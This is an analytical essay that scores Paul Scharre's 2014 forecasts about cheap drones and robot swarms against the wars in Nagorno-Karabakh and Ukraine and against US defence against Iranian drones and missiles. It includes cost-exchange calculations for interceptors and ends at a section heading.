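# Paul Scharre's 2014 forecasts of cheap drones and robot swarms, compared with the wars since

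## What Scharre predicted in 2014, and how the predictions can be checked

*Robotics on the Battlefield* is a pair of reports on military robots that the American defence analyst Paul Scharre published in 2014 at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Scharre had served in Iraq and Afghanistan as an infantryman in the 75th Ranger Regiment, and from 2008 to 2013 he worked on policy for unmanned and autonomous systems in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The first report covers what a single machine can do without a crew on board, and the second covers large numbers of such machines and what they could do by cooperating.

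Scharre called these machines "uninhabited" rather than "unmanned". He explained in *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare* (2015) that "unmanned" suggests people are not involved, when someone still commands the machine from elsewhere. "Drone" is the everyday word for the same thing, whether it is steered by a pilot over radio or by software.

### Part I: the single machine

Part I of *Robotics On The Battlefield* (Scharre, 2014) came out in May 2014 and starts from a worry about American power. Other states were acquiring "anti-access" weapons, such as long-range missiles, that could keep US ships and aircraft at a distance, and armed groups were getting guided weapons too. Scharre offered uninhabited systems as part of the answer. A machine can go farther and stay longer because it has no crew to tire, and a commander can send it where he would not send people because no crew dies if it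 is lost. The subtitle, "Range, Persistence and Daring", refers to these advantages. Scharre compared the drones of 2014 with the tanks and aircraft of 1918, which had filled only niche roles by then.

Scharre thought the obstacle was mostly the Pentagon itself. In *How to Lose the Robotics Revolution*, Scharre (2014) put the share of research, development and procurement money going to unmanned systems at 5 percent. His best example is a pair of nearly identical aircraft, the Army's Gray Eagle and the Air Force's Predator. The Army let enlisted soldiers direct the Gray Eagle from a console but insisted on sending them to the war zone to do it. The Air Force was willing to fly the Predator from the United States but wanted a trained pilot with a joystick for every aircraft. Both requirements followed from the services' assumptions that soldiers deploy and pilots fly. In 2010 Defense Secretary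 Robert Gates directed nearly $50 million towards letting one person control several aircraft, but by Scharre's account the Air Force did not comply. Scharre concluded that the winner of the robotics revolution would be whoever "figures out how best to use it", and not necessarily whoever had the technology first.

### Part II: price and numbers

Part II, "The Coming Swarm", followed in October 2014. Its case for large numbers rests on price. In *America's Secret Weapon for Battlefield Dominance*, a late-2014 essay in The National Interest, Scharre returned to one of "Augustine's Laws". Norman Augustine, an aerospace executive, had observed in 1984 that the cost of a military aircraft was growing exponentially while the defence budget grew only linearly. If both trends continued, the number of aircraft the budget could buy would fall towards zero. Augustine calculated that by 2054 the entire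 budget would buy one plane.

Scharre thought the joke had already come true in milder form. From 2001 to 2008, excluding war funding, the Navy's budget grew by 22% after inflation and the Air Force's by 27%, while the number of combat ships fell by 10% and the number of combat aircraft by nearly 20%. The Navy therefore had about a third more money for each ship. Scharre described a spiral in which a shrinking fleet has to do more with each ship or plane, so planners add features, the price rises, and they can afford even fewer. In *Robotic Swarms Possess Paradigm-Shifting Potential*, from the military communications association AFCEA, he said that crews make this worse, because people on board are a reason to pay for survivability, and a force that can crew only so many vehicles may as well make each one as capable as it can.

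Quality does not fully make up for smaller numbers. Scharre cited a 2008 RAND study of an air war over Taiwan. The study assumed that every missile fired by an American F-22 fighter hit and every Chinese missile aimed at an F-22 missed. The Americans still lost, because their fighters ran out of missiles and the remaining Chinese aircraft went after the tankers and command planes.

Scharre argued that removing the crew breaks the spiral, because a force can then accept losing some of its machines. The Pentagon calls a weapon cheap enough to lose "attritable". In *Robots at War and the Quality of Quantity*, Scharre (2015) argued that no single machine has to survive as long as enough of them do. A force made of many cheap machines loses strength gradually, while a force built around one expensive ship can lose most of its strength in a single hit. He suggested, for instance, fitting robotic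 driving kits, at tens of thousands of dollars apiece, to thousands of old Army vehicles whose armour was too thin to protect people. He recommended a mix of cheap and expensive machines, because expensive aircraft and ships would still be necessary for many purposes.

### What Scharre meant by a swarm

Part II covers coordination as well as numbers. "A deluge is not a swarm," Scharre wrote in *Unleash the Swarm* (2015), part of a series for the website War on the Rocks that restated the report's argument. By a swarm he meant separate elements that "coordinate and adapt their movements" so that they act as a coherent whole. Wolves in the same wood would count as a swarm only if they acted as a pack.

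A swarm can solve a problem even when each member knows very little. Ant colonies, for example, settle on the shorter of two routes to food although no ant compares them. Each ant leaves a scent trail as it returns from the food. Ants on the shorter route get back sooner and more often, so that trail grows stronger and draws more ants. Robots can use similar rules, but Scharre noted that they differ from ants in an important way, because people design robot swarms and give them their task.

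Scharre took his history of warfare from John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, two analysts who had written a RAND monograph on swarming around 2000. He described four forms of warfare, each needing more communication than the last. In a melee, fighters act as uncoordinated individuals. In mass, they fight in ranks, like the Greek phalanx, and support one another. In maneuver, several such formations move separately to outflank the enemy. In a swarm, many small, dispersed elements move on their own but fight as one. Swarming also requires commanders to hand control to the front and accept that isolated elements may die. This makes it hard to do with people, but Scharre thought it "ideal" for robots.

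Arquilla and Ronfeldt's original account, *Swarming and the future of conflict*, is more cautious than this sequence suggests. They wrote that all four forms have existed throughout history, and that mass and maneuver have alternated as the dominant form over the past two centuries. Some of the swarms they described lost. The British beat the Zulu army in 1879 after one early defeat, and later beat the German submarine wolfpacks. Arquilla and Ronfeldt were also writing mainly about small units of soldiers, and about striking from all directions at once. They offered a hypothesis about how communications would change warfare, so the sequence makes Scharre's forecast somewhat more plausible but isn't independent evidence for it.

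*Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) lists four ways to control a swarm: a central planner that gives every machine its task, a hierarchy with squad leaders, machines that vote or bid for tasks, and machines that react to one another like birds in a flock. A central planner can find a good plan quickly but needs a lot of bandwidth. Machines that react to one another can keep working through jamming but are harder to predict. Scharre counts all four as swarms, and in each a person sets the goal.

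### Seven claims

The reports and the articles around them contain seven claims that later events can test.

1. Cheap uninhabited systems bring back mass, meaning military strength that comes from the number of weapons in the fight. In the "Quality of Quantity" article, Scharre wrote that they could "reverse the multi-decade trend in rising platform costs and shrinking quantities". CNAS had already advertised Part II in these terms in August 2014.

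2. They extend range, persistence and risk-taking. This is Part I in one line. CNAS's *The Coming Swarm* (2014), a short piece that Scharre wrote in the week after Part II, has machines operating "with greater range and persistence" than crewed ones and going on "dangerous or even suicidal missions".

3. Salvos saturate defences at a cost that favours the attacker. To saturate a defence is to send more weapons at once than it can engage, so that some get through. Scharre gave the mechanics: missile batteries run out, a gun points one way at a time, and even a laser needs several seconds on each target. The money side is the cost-exchange ratio, the defender's cost of stopping one weapon divided by the attacker's cost of that weapon. Scharre first said that it favoured the attacker when discussing missiles and interceptors. For drones, Scharre in *Counter-Swarm* (2015) gave the example of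 a million-dollar missile fired at a thousand-dollar drone, a ratio of 1,000.

4. Cooperative swarms change how forces fight. In Defense News' *Swarming the Battlefield* (2015), Scharre wrote of robot swarms that "they will change how militaries fight". According to Scharre (2014), in *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II*, the gains are in coordination, intelligence and speed as well as mass. His examples include attacks from several directions at once, communications networks that repair themselves, and groups of decoys that pass for a much larger force.

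5. Large numbers will need mission-level control, in which a person gives a group of machines a task and the machines work out their own movements. Steering each one remotely, Scharre wrote in "Unleash the Swarm", "would be cost-prohibitive in terms of personnel requirements".

6. The technology comes from commerce, spreads widely, and is taken up first by those with fewer institutional hurdles. Scharre wrote in "Counter-Swarm" that the enabling innovations "are driven by the commercial sector, and thus will be widely available". He expected states and armed groups with less invested in expensive ships and aircraft to be keener than the US military, and he thought enemy swarms might be "the real game-changer".

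7. The United States may be the side that brings the numbers, if it overcomes resistance in its own services. "Quality of Quantity" has the hope, that America "could be showing up with better technology and greater numbers". The condition comes from Part I and "How to Lose the Robotics Revolution".

Several of these claims have two parts, and one part can be true when the other is false. For example, a salvo may overwhelm a defence and still cost more than the damage it does. Scharre did not present the attacker's cost advantage as permanent, and much of "Counter-Swarm" concerns cheaper ways to stop drones, including machine guns, lasers, microwaves, jamming and other drones. A force could refute the fifth claim more simply than the others, by finding enough pilots to fly a very large number of drones with each pilot controlling one at a time.

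### Why scoring is hard

Scharre's 2014 forecasts give hardly any dates. His colleagues Robert Work and Shawn Brimley (2014), in *20YY*, published that January, deliberately left the last two digits of the year blank to avoid arguing over the decade, while insisting that the robotic age was "only a matter of when". Their forecast can't be proved wrong, however late the robotic age arrives. T.X. Hammes (2014), another American strategist, did set a deadline in *The Future of Warfare*, telling US forces to expect attack by cheap drones on every combat deployment "within the decade". Journalists added a timeframe to Scharre's forecasts. Kredo (2014), in *‘Swarms of Cooperative, Autonomous’ Robots to Hit Battlefields*, wrote that the swarms would arrive "in the near future".

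Scharre also gave no probabilities, and he hedged his wording. His claim that swarms "have the potential" to do something would be true even if no swarm ever fought. He was bolder in the Defense News article, where he wrote that robot swarms "are real, they're here". He was referring to a 2014 Office of Naval Research demonstration on the James River, in which one sailor directed a group of small boats that escorted a ship and coordinated their own movements. But nearly three months later, in "Counter-Swarm", he called swarm warfare "only in the very earliest stages of development". Swarms had already been demonstrated when he made the fourth claim, so the fair test of that claim is their use in war.

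Much of the text is also advice. AFCEA's *Pockets of Resistance Threaten Robotics Funding* lists Part I's recommendations for each service, including that the Army drop its ban on evacuating casualties in uninhabited vehicles. CNAS (2014) listed recommendations from Part II for defensive boat swarms, several years of funded experiments and robots to clear mines from beaches. Advice can't be checked as true or false, but it influences the forecasts around it, because a writer who wants the Pentagon to spend money has a reason to make the predicted changes sound close.

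Scharre was not alone in these forecasts. Work and Brimley had already described expendable machines in large quantities, favourable cost-exchange ratios, swarms under mission-level control and technology driven by commerce. They also thanked Scharre for his help, so the influence probably ran both ways. Hammes favoured the "small, many, and smart" over the few and exquisite. Well before any of them, Libicki, in *The Small and the Many*, had expected large, complex and scarce platforms to give way. If cheap mass has arrived, the credit for predicting it belongs to a school of thought, whose views Scharre's reports state clearly and in unusual detail.

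For the fourth claim, the definition of a swarm matters most. A later article in War on the Rocks reserves the word for systems that adapt in real time with no central controller and no leader drone. By that definition, 500 drones flying scripted formations for one operator are not a swarm, even if each picks its own target. Scharre's own definition is looser and is the right one for judging his forecasts, but it still requires the drones to adapt to one another. Many of the drones in recent wars do not. A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small machine that a pilot flies by looking through its camera, often used once as a weapon. A one-way attack drone, such as Iran's Shahed, flies to a target and explodes there. Some drones have terminal guidance, software that steers them over the last stretch even if the pilot's link is lost. This gives each drone some autonomy but does not coordinate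 it with others. A thousand such drones launched together would be evidence for mass and perhaps for saturation, but not for swarming.

Each claim receives one of five verdicts. A claim is "borne out" if events match its substance, and "partly borne out" if one half holds and the other fails or remains open. "Not yet" means that something has not happened but nothing has ruled it out, which is generous after twelve years but fair where Scharre set no deadline. "Contradicted" means that events went the other way. "Too vague to score" means that no outcome could have counted against the claim. The seventh claim comes closest to that, because if the United States fails to buy cheap drones in quantity, Scharre's warning about its military services looks right and his hope, which was conditional, is not strictly wrong.

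## The battlefield record in Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine

In the autumn of 2020 Azerbaijan defeated Armenia in a 44-day war over Nagorno-Karabakh, a mountainous enclave that Armenian forces had held since the 1990s. Azerbaijan's defence ministry published a stream of videos of drones blowing up guns, trucks and tanks, and many analysts concluded that the drones had won the war. European Security & Defence (2021), a trade magazine, called it the first modern war "primarily decided by unmanned weapons". The war supports Scharre's first claim, that cheap uninhabited systems bring back mass, only if Azerbaijan had a large number of drones.

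### Nagorno-Karabakh: a small number of good aircraft

Azerbaijan relied on two kinds of armed drone. The first was the Bayraktar TB2, a reusable aircraft that carries up to four small guided munitions. Azerbaijan bought it from Turkey, possibly as late as June 2020. The second was the loitering munition, which circles over an area until it has a target and then dives into it. According to *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2020), Azerbaijan already owned several Israeli types, including the Harop, Orbiter and SkyStriker.

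The best evidence of what the drones did comes from Oryx, a website that counts a loss only when a photograph or video proves it. Mitzer and Oliemans (2021), who write for the site, credited TB2s with 567 ground targets and loitering munitions with 74 more. The Israeli military analyst Eado Hecht (2022), in *Drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh War*, made a few corrections to Oryx's list and counted 563 for all drones together. He also doubted that anyone could reliably tell which of the two types had hit a target. TB2s filmed most of the published strikes, and in some of the videos the TB2 may only have been watching while a loitering munition hit the target.

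Hecht's total averages about 13 targets a day over the 44 days. He raised this to 22 by assuming that drones also accounted for three-quarters of the larger losses that Azerbaijan's president claimed. Neither government has released reliable figures for how many drones were used, but these rates give some idea of how many were needed. Four TB2 flights a day could destroy 13 targets if every munition hit, and six could destroy 22. Some munitions certainly missed, and Azerbaijan did not publish how many, but a fairly small fleet could have flown several times as many sorties. The campaign was a success for a modest number of capable aircraft, so it is weak evidence for mass.

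Azerbaijan's nearest equivalent to Scharre's expendable machines was the An-2, a Soviet biplane from the 1940s best known as a crop duster. Fogel and Mathewson (2021), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, described how Azerbaijan used An-2s as decoys. Engineers probably fitted an autopilot. The plane then flew slowly towards the Armenian lines, often carrying a bomb so that the defenders could not safely ignore it. When they fired at it, they revealed the position of their launcher, which Azerbaijan could then attack. Satellite images showed 61 An-2s at Yevlakh airfield on 28 August and 26 on 3 October, a week into the war. Open-source researchers documented the loss of at least 11.

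Scharre had proposed nearly the same thing for the US Army's old armoured vehicles. But Israel had already used bait drones against Syrian air defences in 1982, and a few dozen biplanes are too few to count as a mass.

Hecht also thinks the drones' part in the victory has been exaggerated. Azerbaijan admitted to at least 2,900 dead, against almost 4,000 Armenian dead and missing, and its ground attacks failed repeatedly in the first days. He accepts that Azerbaijan could not have done so well without drones, but its infantry still had to win a hard fight against an equal enemy. Armenia's poor air defences also helped. Most of its missile systems were old models that either could not reach a TB2 or could not detect one, and Hecht puts the number of modern Tor launchers at six. CSIS likewise warned about drawing lessons from a war in which one side had so little that could shoot down a drone.

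Loss counts like these have other weaknesses. Azerbaijan released videos only of successes, and its written claims kept changing. It claimed 61 air-defence targets on 7 October and cut the total to 27 two days later, but the president's final figure was 73. Any count that depends on pictures is also biased towards drones, because drones film their own attacks, unlike howitzers.

### Ukraine: millions of small ones

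After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the TB2 faced stronger defences. Stacie Pettyjohn's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), a CNAS study of the war up to September 2023, describes how it fared. In the first days Ukrainian TB2s attacked Russian columns almost freely, because Russian commanders had restricted their air-defence crews for fear of hitting friendly aircraft. In March the Russians began using their missiles properly and shot down most of the TB2s, which then largely disappeared from the battlefield.

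Small drones did not survive well either. Pettyjohn cites an estimate by RUSI, a British defence think tank, that Ukraine had lost 90 percent of its drones by the summer of 2022. On average, a quadcopter lasted three flights and a military drone six. But Ukraine could replace quadcopters. Both armies chose to buy more cheap drones instead of protecting their existing ones against jamming, which would have raised the price. Russia eventually had so many Orlan-10 surveillance drones that Ukrainian crews sometimes let one pass, knowing another would follow. Pettyjohn calls this "resiliency through reconstitution", which is very close to Scharre's case for attritable machines.

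Ukraine's drone output has grown enormously, though the figures are rough. The government's "army of drones" programme bought several thousand in its first seven months, starting in July 2022. At the end of 2023 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced a plan to make about a million. By July 2026 he was saying that Ukraine made 10 million a year and wanted to reach 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). The 10 million was partly a forecast, since a month earlier he had said Ukraine would reach that total by the end of the year (Kostenko, in the Ukrainian outlet DSnews, 2026).

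Other people gave a much lower number at about the same time. Korshak (2026), in *Ukrainian Military Calls on NATO Allies to Help Build Record 20 Million Drones*, reported that a senior defence ministry official considered four million drones a year nowhere near enough. Scharre also used four million in *Losing the War of the Future*, his 2026 article for Foreign Affairs. The lower figure may be older, or the officials may have been counting different things.

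The newest evidence fits the higher figure better. In late November the soldier and former member of parliament Yehor Firsov told RBC-Ukraine (2026), in *8–9 Million FPV Drones Made in Ukraine This Year*, that the country would make that many first-person-view drones in 2026, not counting bombers, fixed-wing drones and interceptors. The defence ministry has firmer data than this one man's estimate, but only on its procurement agency's orders and deliveries. It said in October that the agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many. Powers (2026) reported these figures in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, but the headline wrongly presents them as national production, and 3.7 times as many is an increase of 270%, not 370%.

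The Russian figures are for planned production and come from Ukraine, Russia's enemy. Ukraine's General Staff said that Russia intended to build more than 7 million FPV drones in 2026, about 3 million more than the year before, and Ukrainian intelligence put the plan at 7.3 million. Even if the figures for both countries are double the true numbers, the two would still be making more than 8 million drones a year between them.

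### Casualties and the shrinking assault group

Weak weapons, even in large numbers, may not add up to military strength. Pettyjohn judged that artillery still dominated when she wrote. A shell carries more explosive than a small drone can, and a battery can fire many shells quickly. FPV drones disabled tanks more often than they destroyed them, and artillery or aircraft then finished off the disabled ones. She thought the most important use of drones was finding targets.

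That balance has since shifted toward drones. Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at RUSI, wrote in *America's Drone Delusion*, published by Foreign Affairs in December 2025, that small drones accounted for "up to 70 percent" of battlefield casualties in some parts of the front. In June 2026 Scharre wrote that drones were causing the majority of Russian casualties and had supplanted artillery. Their agreement makes the trend somewhat more credible, because Bronk is sceptical about buying drones on a large scale while Scharre wants America to buy many more.

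The percentages deserve less trust. Neither man says who estimated his figure or how, and Bronk's is a maximum for certain sectors, which people could easily misread as an average for the war. The bias towards weapons that carry cameras affects these figures too, and they also depend on which weapon gets the credit when an FPV stops a vehicle and a shell kills the crew as they climb out.

Strike videos are even less useful for judging how well the drones work, because almost all of them show hits. A thousand videos could come from 2,000 launches or 20,000. Pettyjohn therefore used them only as evidence that a type of drone had attacked a type of target.

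The effect on troops is easier to see. The return to using weapons in large numbers has made it very dangerous to concentrate soldiers. Firsov said that Russian assault groups had 30 to 50 men early in the war and now have two to four, which he attributed to the number of drones. Reconnaissance drones let a Ukrainian commander see on screens who is moving and where, and an FPV drone can catch almost anyone it is sent after. Pettyjohn had already reported in 2024 that drones made it hard for either army to concentrate forces or achieve surprise, although she thought attacks were still possible after long bombardment.

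### Range

Small drones do only modestly well on range, the first part of Scharre's second claim. Pettyjohn estimates that an FPV reaches roughly six times as far as the most advanced antitank weapon, but that still limits it to targets near the front. Commercial quadcopters have short endurance and carry little. Their pilots have to stay near where the drones are flying, and both armies hunt the pilots.

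Ukraine's long-range strikes rely on a different and much rarer type of drone. Scharre wrote in his Foreign Affairs article that Ukraine builds strike drones that fly up to 600 miles and can navigate without GPS by comparing camera images with stored satellite images. Ukraine was making about 300 long-range drones a day in August 2026, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). That is about 110,000 a year, or around 1 percent of the 10 million that Zelensky expected. Pettyjohn concluded that Ukraine could not have hit targets deep inside Russia and Crimea without such drones.

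One-way attack drones were cheap enough to give Ukraine a long-range force it could not otherwise have afforded, and to let Russia keep attacking almost every night after running down its missile stocks. This is somewhat different from the advantage Scharre described in Part I, which came from removing the crew. Cruise missiles have no crew either, and Russia was firing them at Ukrainian cities from the first day.

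In Operation Spider's Web, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine overcame the short range of small drones by driving them close to their targets. Its security service, the SBU, hid 117 drones in cabins on lorries, which drivers parked near Russian air bases. One of the bases was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The SBU said the drones hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and ten destroyed. Scharre had anticipated the general idea in 2015, when he wrote that small aircraft "would require a means of getting to the fight". He suggested submarines, missile boats and cargo planes, but not lorries.

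The results were larger at sea. Ukraine had hardly any navy, but by Scharre's account it used explosive drone boats and antiship missiles to sink 13 ships of Russia's Black Sea Fleet and damage dozens more in two years of war. Missiles accounted for some of these losses, including the fleet's flagship, the Moskva, in April 2022. But drones clearly extended Ukraine's reach by helping it attack the fleet far from the Ukrainian coast.

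### Persistence

In Azerbaijan's war, drone persistence worked as Scharre expected. Hecht describes drones making long sweeps with several kinds of camera and finding vehicles that Armenian crews had hidden in woods or under nets. In one case, Azerbaijani operators watched a Tor launcher from a safe distance until its crew folded the antenna and drove it into a garage. The operators then hit it with several loitering munitions.

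In Ukraine an aircraft of that kind could not stay over the front for long without being shot down. Drones are still overhead nearly all the time, because units keep sending up new ones. Scharre treated endurance and numbers as separate advantages, but on this front continuous coverage has depended on the supply of drones and pilots, since no single drone can stay overhead for long.

### Daring, and the missing robot vanguard

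The evidence for risk-taking is the strongest of the three. Pettyjohn found that drones were no more likely to survive than crewed aircraft, but that commanders still sent them on missions with a low chance of success. After losing 90 percent of its drones in a few months, Ukraine started a fundraising campaign and bought more, whereas an air force that lost crewed aircraft at that rate would stop flying. Few commanders would have ordered the An-2, drone boat and Spider's Web attacks with people on board.

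Scharre's forecast has been less accurate on land. He wrote that robots could be "the vanguard of an advance", flushing out the enemy, flanking them or making feints, with soldiers following. In December 2024 Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade said that it had attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, using only ground robots and drones. But through 2025 both armies used ground robots mostly to haul supplies and bring back the wounded. The men in Firsov's groups of two to four are doing the job that Scharre wanted to give to robots, and Firsov says that Russia can take territory only with infantry assaults. If a cheap ground robot could cross broken terrain and hold a trench, Russia would have every reason to send it first.

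### Evolution, revolution or a peculiar war

Pettyjohn concluded, as her title indicates, that drones had transformed the battlefield through evolution rather than revolution. People still piloted most drones, few were connected to broad networks, and small warheads kept their effects local. She also observed that neither side could keep an advantage, because the parts were commercially available and each side soon copied the other's successes. Ukraine began using FPV drones as weapons, for example, and by the summer of 2023 Russia was using them against Ukraine's offensive.

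Later events have weakened her point about artillery but supported her point about copying, since Russia's planned output of FPV drones for 2026 is not far below Firsov's estimate for Ukraine. Scharre's first two claims also don't require a "revolution". Mass can return to the battlefield without giving either side a decisive edge, particularly when both sides have it.

Bronk's objection is more serious because it concerns whether the result would hold anywhere else. He accepts that small drones have fundamentally changed infantry combat, but points out that they did so on a thinly manned front of more than 600 miles, where neither side controls the air. Both armies lost much of their armour and many of their best units early on, and neither has managed large-scale combined-arms manoeuvre since mid-2023. Instead, small groups of infantry make probing attacks through minefields, and cheap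 quadcopters are very well suited to this kind of fighting. A war between America and China over the Pacific would be very different. Bronk notes that China, which has the world's largest drone industry, has been prioritising crewed aircraft, large warships and missiles.

James Andreasen (2026), in *"We Fight Differently" Is Not a Plan*, responds to American officers who use a version of this argument to dismiss Ukraine's experience. He helped arrange for Ukrainian drone teams to join the opposing force in Combined Resolve, an exercise in Bavaria in April and May 2026. About 3,500 Americans took part, mostly from an armoured brigade with its standard jammers and counter-drone equipment. The Ukrainians found the brigade's moving vehicles within minutes, helped by the dust the vehicles raised, and simulated strikes followed. The brigade was wiped out in the simulation, and the controllers had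 to put vehicles back into play so the exercise could continue.

Andreasen says he expected the Americans to lose and hoped it would wake up the Army. Controllers also scored hits by a set of rules, and the results may differ from those of real strikes. The exercise still weakens one part of Bronk's case, because it involved an intact brigade trying to maneuver rather than the remains of a Russian one. Andreasen gives more credit to the way the Ukrainians shared information between scouts and strike crews than to the drones themselves. None of this applies to a naval and air war in the Pacific.

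Lebanon may be the better test of whether the success of small drones depends on who controls the air. Dougherty (2026) writes in *Achieving Breakthrough* that Hezbollah has inflicted serious damage on Israeli forces there with drones similar to Ukraine's. Israel's air force has had almost complete freedom of action since 1982, as Hecht noted when he warned that drones would be an enormous leap for Hezbollah in particular. If small drones can hurt an army that has control of the air, their success does not depend entirely on the stalemate in the air over Ukraine. But Bronk could fairly say that nobody has yet seen cheap drones stop an offensive by a force with air superiority.

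### The verdicts

The fighting has confirmed Claim 1, that cheap uninhabited systems bring back mass. Almost all the evidence comes from Ukraine rather than Nagorno-Karabakh. In Ukraine, two armies build drones by the million, accept losing most of them and inflict a large share of casualties with them. Bronk may be right that the same mass would matter much less in the Pacific, but Claim 1 is only that large numbers would return. The fighting cannot settle Scharre's stronger suggestion, that cheap systems could reverse decades of rising platform costs, because that depends on what governments buy.

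The wars partly support claim 2. Drones have clearly made commanders more willing to take risks in the air and at sea, and they have given Ukraine a reach it could not otherwise have afforded. An individual drone can persist only where air defences are weak, and elsewhere persistence requires a constant supply of replacements. Ground robots, which were expected to lead advances, have not yet replaced infantry in that role.

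## What attack and defence cost, and who bought the cheap weapons

Scharre's third claim is that salvos of cheap weapons saturate defences and cost the attacker less than they cost the defender. The best evidence comes from the Middle East, where American forces have been shooting down Iranian-made drones and missiles since October 2023. The same fighting also helps test his sixth and seventh claims, about who would adopt cheap weapons first and whether the United States would have more weapons than its opponents.

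### The Red Sea, 2023 to 2025

In November 2023 the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls parts of Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea. Pettyjohn and Campbell (2025), in *Countering the Swarm*, cite a count of 315 attacks by the end of 2024. US ships and aircraft shot down an estimated 480 drones in about the same period. Only 18 percent of the attacks caused damage, mainly to commercial ships, and none directly damaged an American warship.

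The early attacks used one or two drones at a time, too few to saturate any defences. Later salvos were larger and mixed drones with ballistic missiles. At least one cruise missile came within a mile of a destroyer before the ship's gun, its last line of defence, shot it down.

To stop these attacks, the Navy fired 120 SM-2 missiles, 80 SM-6s, 20 SM-3s and 20 Evolved Seasparrows. They cost more than a billion dollars, or over $4 million per missile, and Navy Secretary John Phelan called the remaining stocks "dangerously low". Pettyjohn and Campbell think the Houthis were trying to wear the Americans down until a ship ran short of interceptors. American aircraft bombed more than 1,000 targets in Yemen, and a month into the bombing, Houthi drone attacks had fallen by 55 percent. The United States and the Houthis agreed a ceasefire in May 2025.

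The only drone attack to kill US troops in the region between October 2023 and February 2024 involved a single drone. On 28 January 2024 it hit a housing unit at Tower 22, an outpost on the border of Jordan and Syria, killing three soldiers and injuring 40. The outpost's radar had detected it, but the crew dismissed the signal as possible "birds or trash".

### One large salvo, then many

Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024 is a more direct test of saturation, because Iran launched a large salvo at once. The defenders stopped most of it and used only a small part of the US interceptor stock. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* estimates that US ships fired four to seven SM-3s, which are built to hit ballistic missiles. In the Twelve-Day War of 2025, US forces fired around 80 SM-3s and more than 150 interceptors from THAAD, a land-based system that also defends against ballistic missiles.

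The largest test began on 28 February 2026, when the United States went to war with Iran. In the 39 days before a ceasefire on 8 April, Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region, according to Scharre's article in Foreign Affairs. Seven US service members died, and Iranian attacks destroyed or damaged at least eight US aircraft.

Scharre (2026) attributes the costliest of these losses, a $300 million E-3 Sentry early-warning aircraft, to a missile attack. Missiles also struck five KC-135 refuelling aircraft and several ground radars, so they account for at least six of the eight or more aircraft. Scharre uses the losses to introduce an argument about cheap drones and AI, but they are mostly evidence about missiles. Drones may have helped by keeping the defenders busy, though a list of losses cannot show how often that happened.

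Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days but could not keep up that rate. After a week, its drone launches were down by 83 percent and its missile launches by 90 percent. Park, in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, describes the interception rate as high but not perfect. The weapons that got through caused casualties and extensive damage to bases but did not diminish American and allied operations. Scharre's total of 1,700 missiles and drones shot down looks low by comparison, at only about a quarter of the 6,600 Iran launched. That total may be an early or partial count, and some weapons probably crashed or missed without being fired at, so the fraction is not a reliable interception rate.

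The salvos were more successful at using up interceptors. Fox News reported a CSIS estimate that US forces fired between 1,060 and 1,430 Patriots in the 39 days, more than half the prewar stock. Fighting later resumed, and around 800 were left by the end of July, according to Korte (2026) in Stars and Stripes. Lockheed Martin makes about 600 of the current model a year, and roughly half go to other countries. *Why the US needs to rebuild its missile interceptor arsenal* (Watkins, 2026) still reported critical shortages in mid-September.

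The THAAD estimates are less certain. According to Responsible Statecraft, CSIS thought in April that US forces might have fired as many as 290 of 360 interceptors, which would have left 70. By July, CSIS estimated that about 250 remained. The Pentagon had received no new interceptors since August 2023, so CSIS must have revised its estimates.

Cheap drones caused little of the shortage of Patriots and THAADs. CSIS found that US forces had fired Patriots and SM-6s at drones only "in rare cases", although the Gulf states may have done so early in the war. The Americans and their partners mostly used air-to-air missiles and guns mounted on helicopters and planes. The shortage is therefore better evidence for Scharre's original argument about missiles and interceptors than for his later one about drones.

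### Working out the cost-exchange ratio

Scharre's 2026 article prices a Patriot at $4 million and a Shahed at $35,000, or $7,000 by some recent estimates. The table shows the price of several interceptors divided by each Shahed price. A result above 1 means the defender pays more than the attacker.

| Interceptor | Price | Against a $35,000 Shahed | Against a $7,000 Shahed | Source for the interceptor's price |
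|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | $4 million | 114 | 571 | Scharre |
| AIM-120 air-to-air missile | $1.03 million | 29 | 147 | CSIS |
| AIM-9X air-to-air missile | $447,000 | 13 | 64 | CSIS |
| Coyote interceptor drone | $125,000 | 3.6 | 18 | Scharre |
| APKWS guided rocket | under $40,000 | under 1.2 | under 5.8 | Pettyjohn and Campbell |
| Merops interceptor drone | $15,000 | 0.4 | 2.1 | Scharre |

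Only the Merops costs less than its target, and only if a Shahed costs $35,000. At $7,000, the Shahed is cheaper than everything in the table, so the uncertainty about its price is large enough to change which side has the cost advantage.

The ratio also leaves out the value of what the defender is protecting. Suppose a Shahed is heading for a $300 million E-3. A $4 million Patriot is worth firing if the drone has more than about a 1.3 percent chance of destroying the aircraft, because 1.3 percent of $300 million is roughly $4 million. In the Red Sea, Navy leaders likewise called the ratio secondary when ships and sailors were at risk. Scharre's comment that shooting down a Shahed with a Patriot "will only ever be a Pyrrhic victory" is therefore too strong.

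The ratios in the table are based on one shot per drone. The US Navy fires about two interceptors at each incoming missile, in case one fails. Firing two Patriots at each $35,000 Shahed would raise the ratio to 229. But the attacker also pays for drones that crash or miss before anyone shoots at them.

Missile stocks probably limit defence more than money does. Firing one Patriot at each of Iran's 4,400 drones would have cost $17.6 billion, well below the $95 billion the Pentagon requested for munitions in its 2027 budget. But the CSIS estimates imply a prewar stock of only about 2,300 Patriots, so the United States would have run out after roughly half the drones. The first missiles from a new order now take three years or more to arrive.

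Finally, the defender can attack the launchers. In Yemen and Iran, launches fell during heavy American bombing, so defenders needed fewer interceptors. The ratio does not include the cost of the bombing.

### Shmuel's objection and the cheap interceptors

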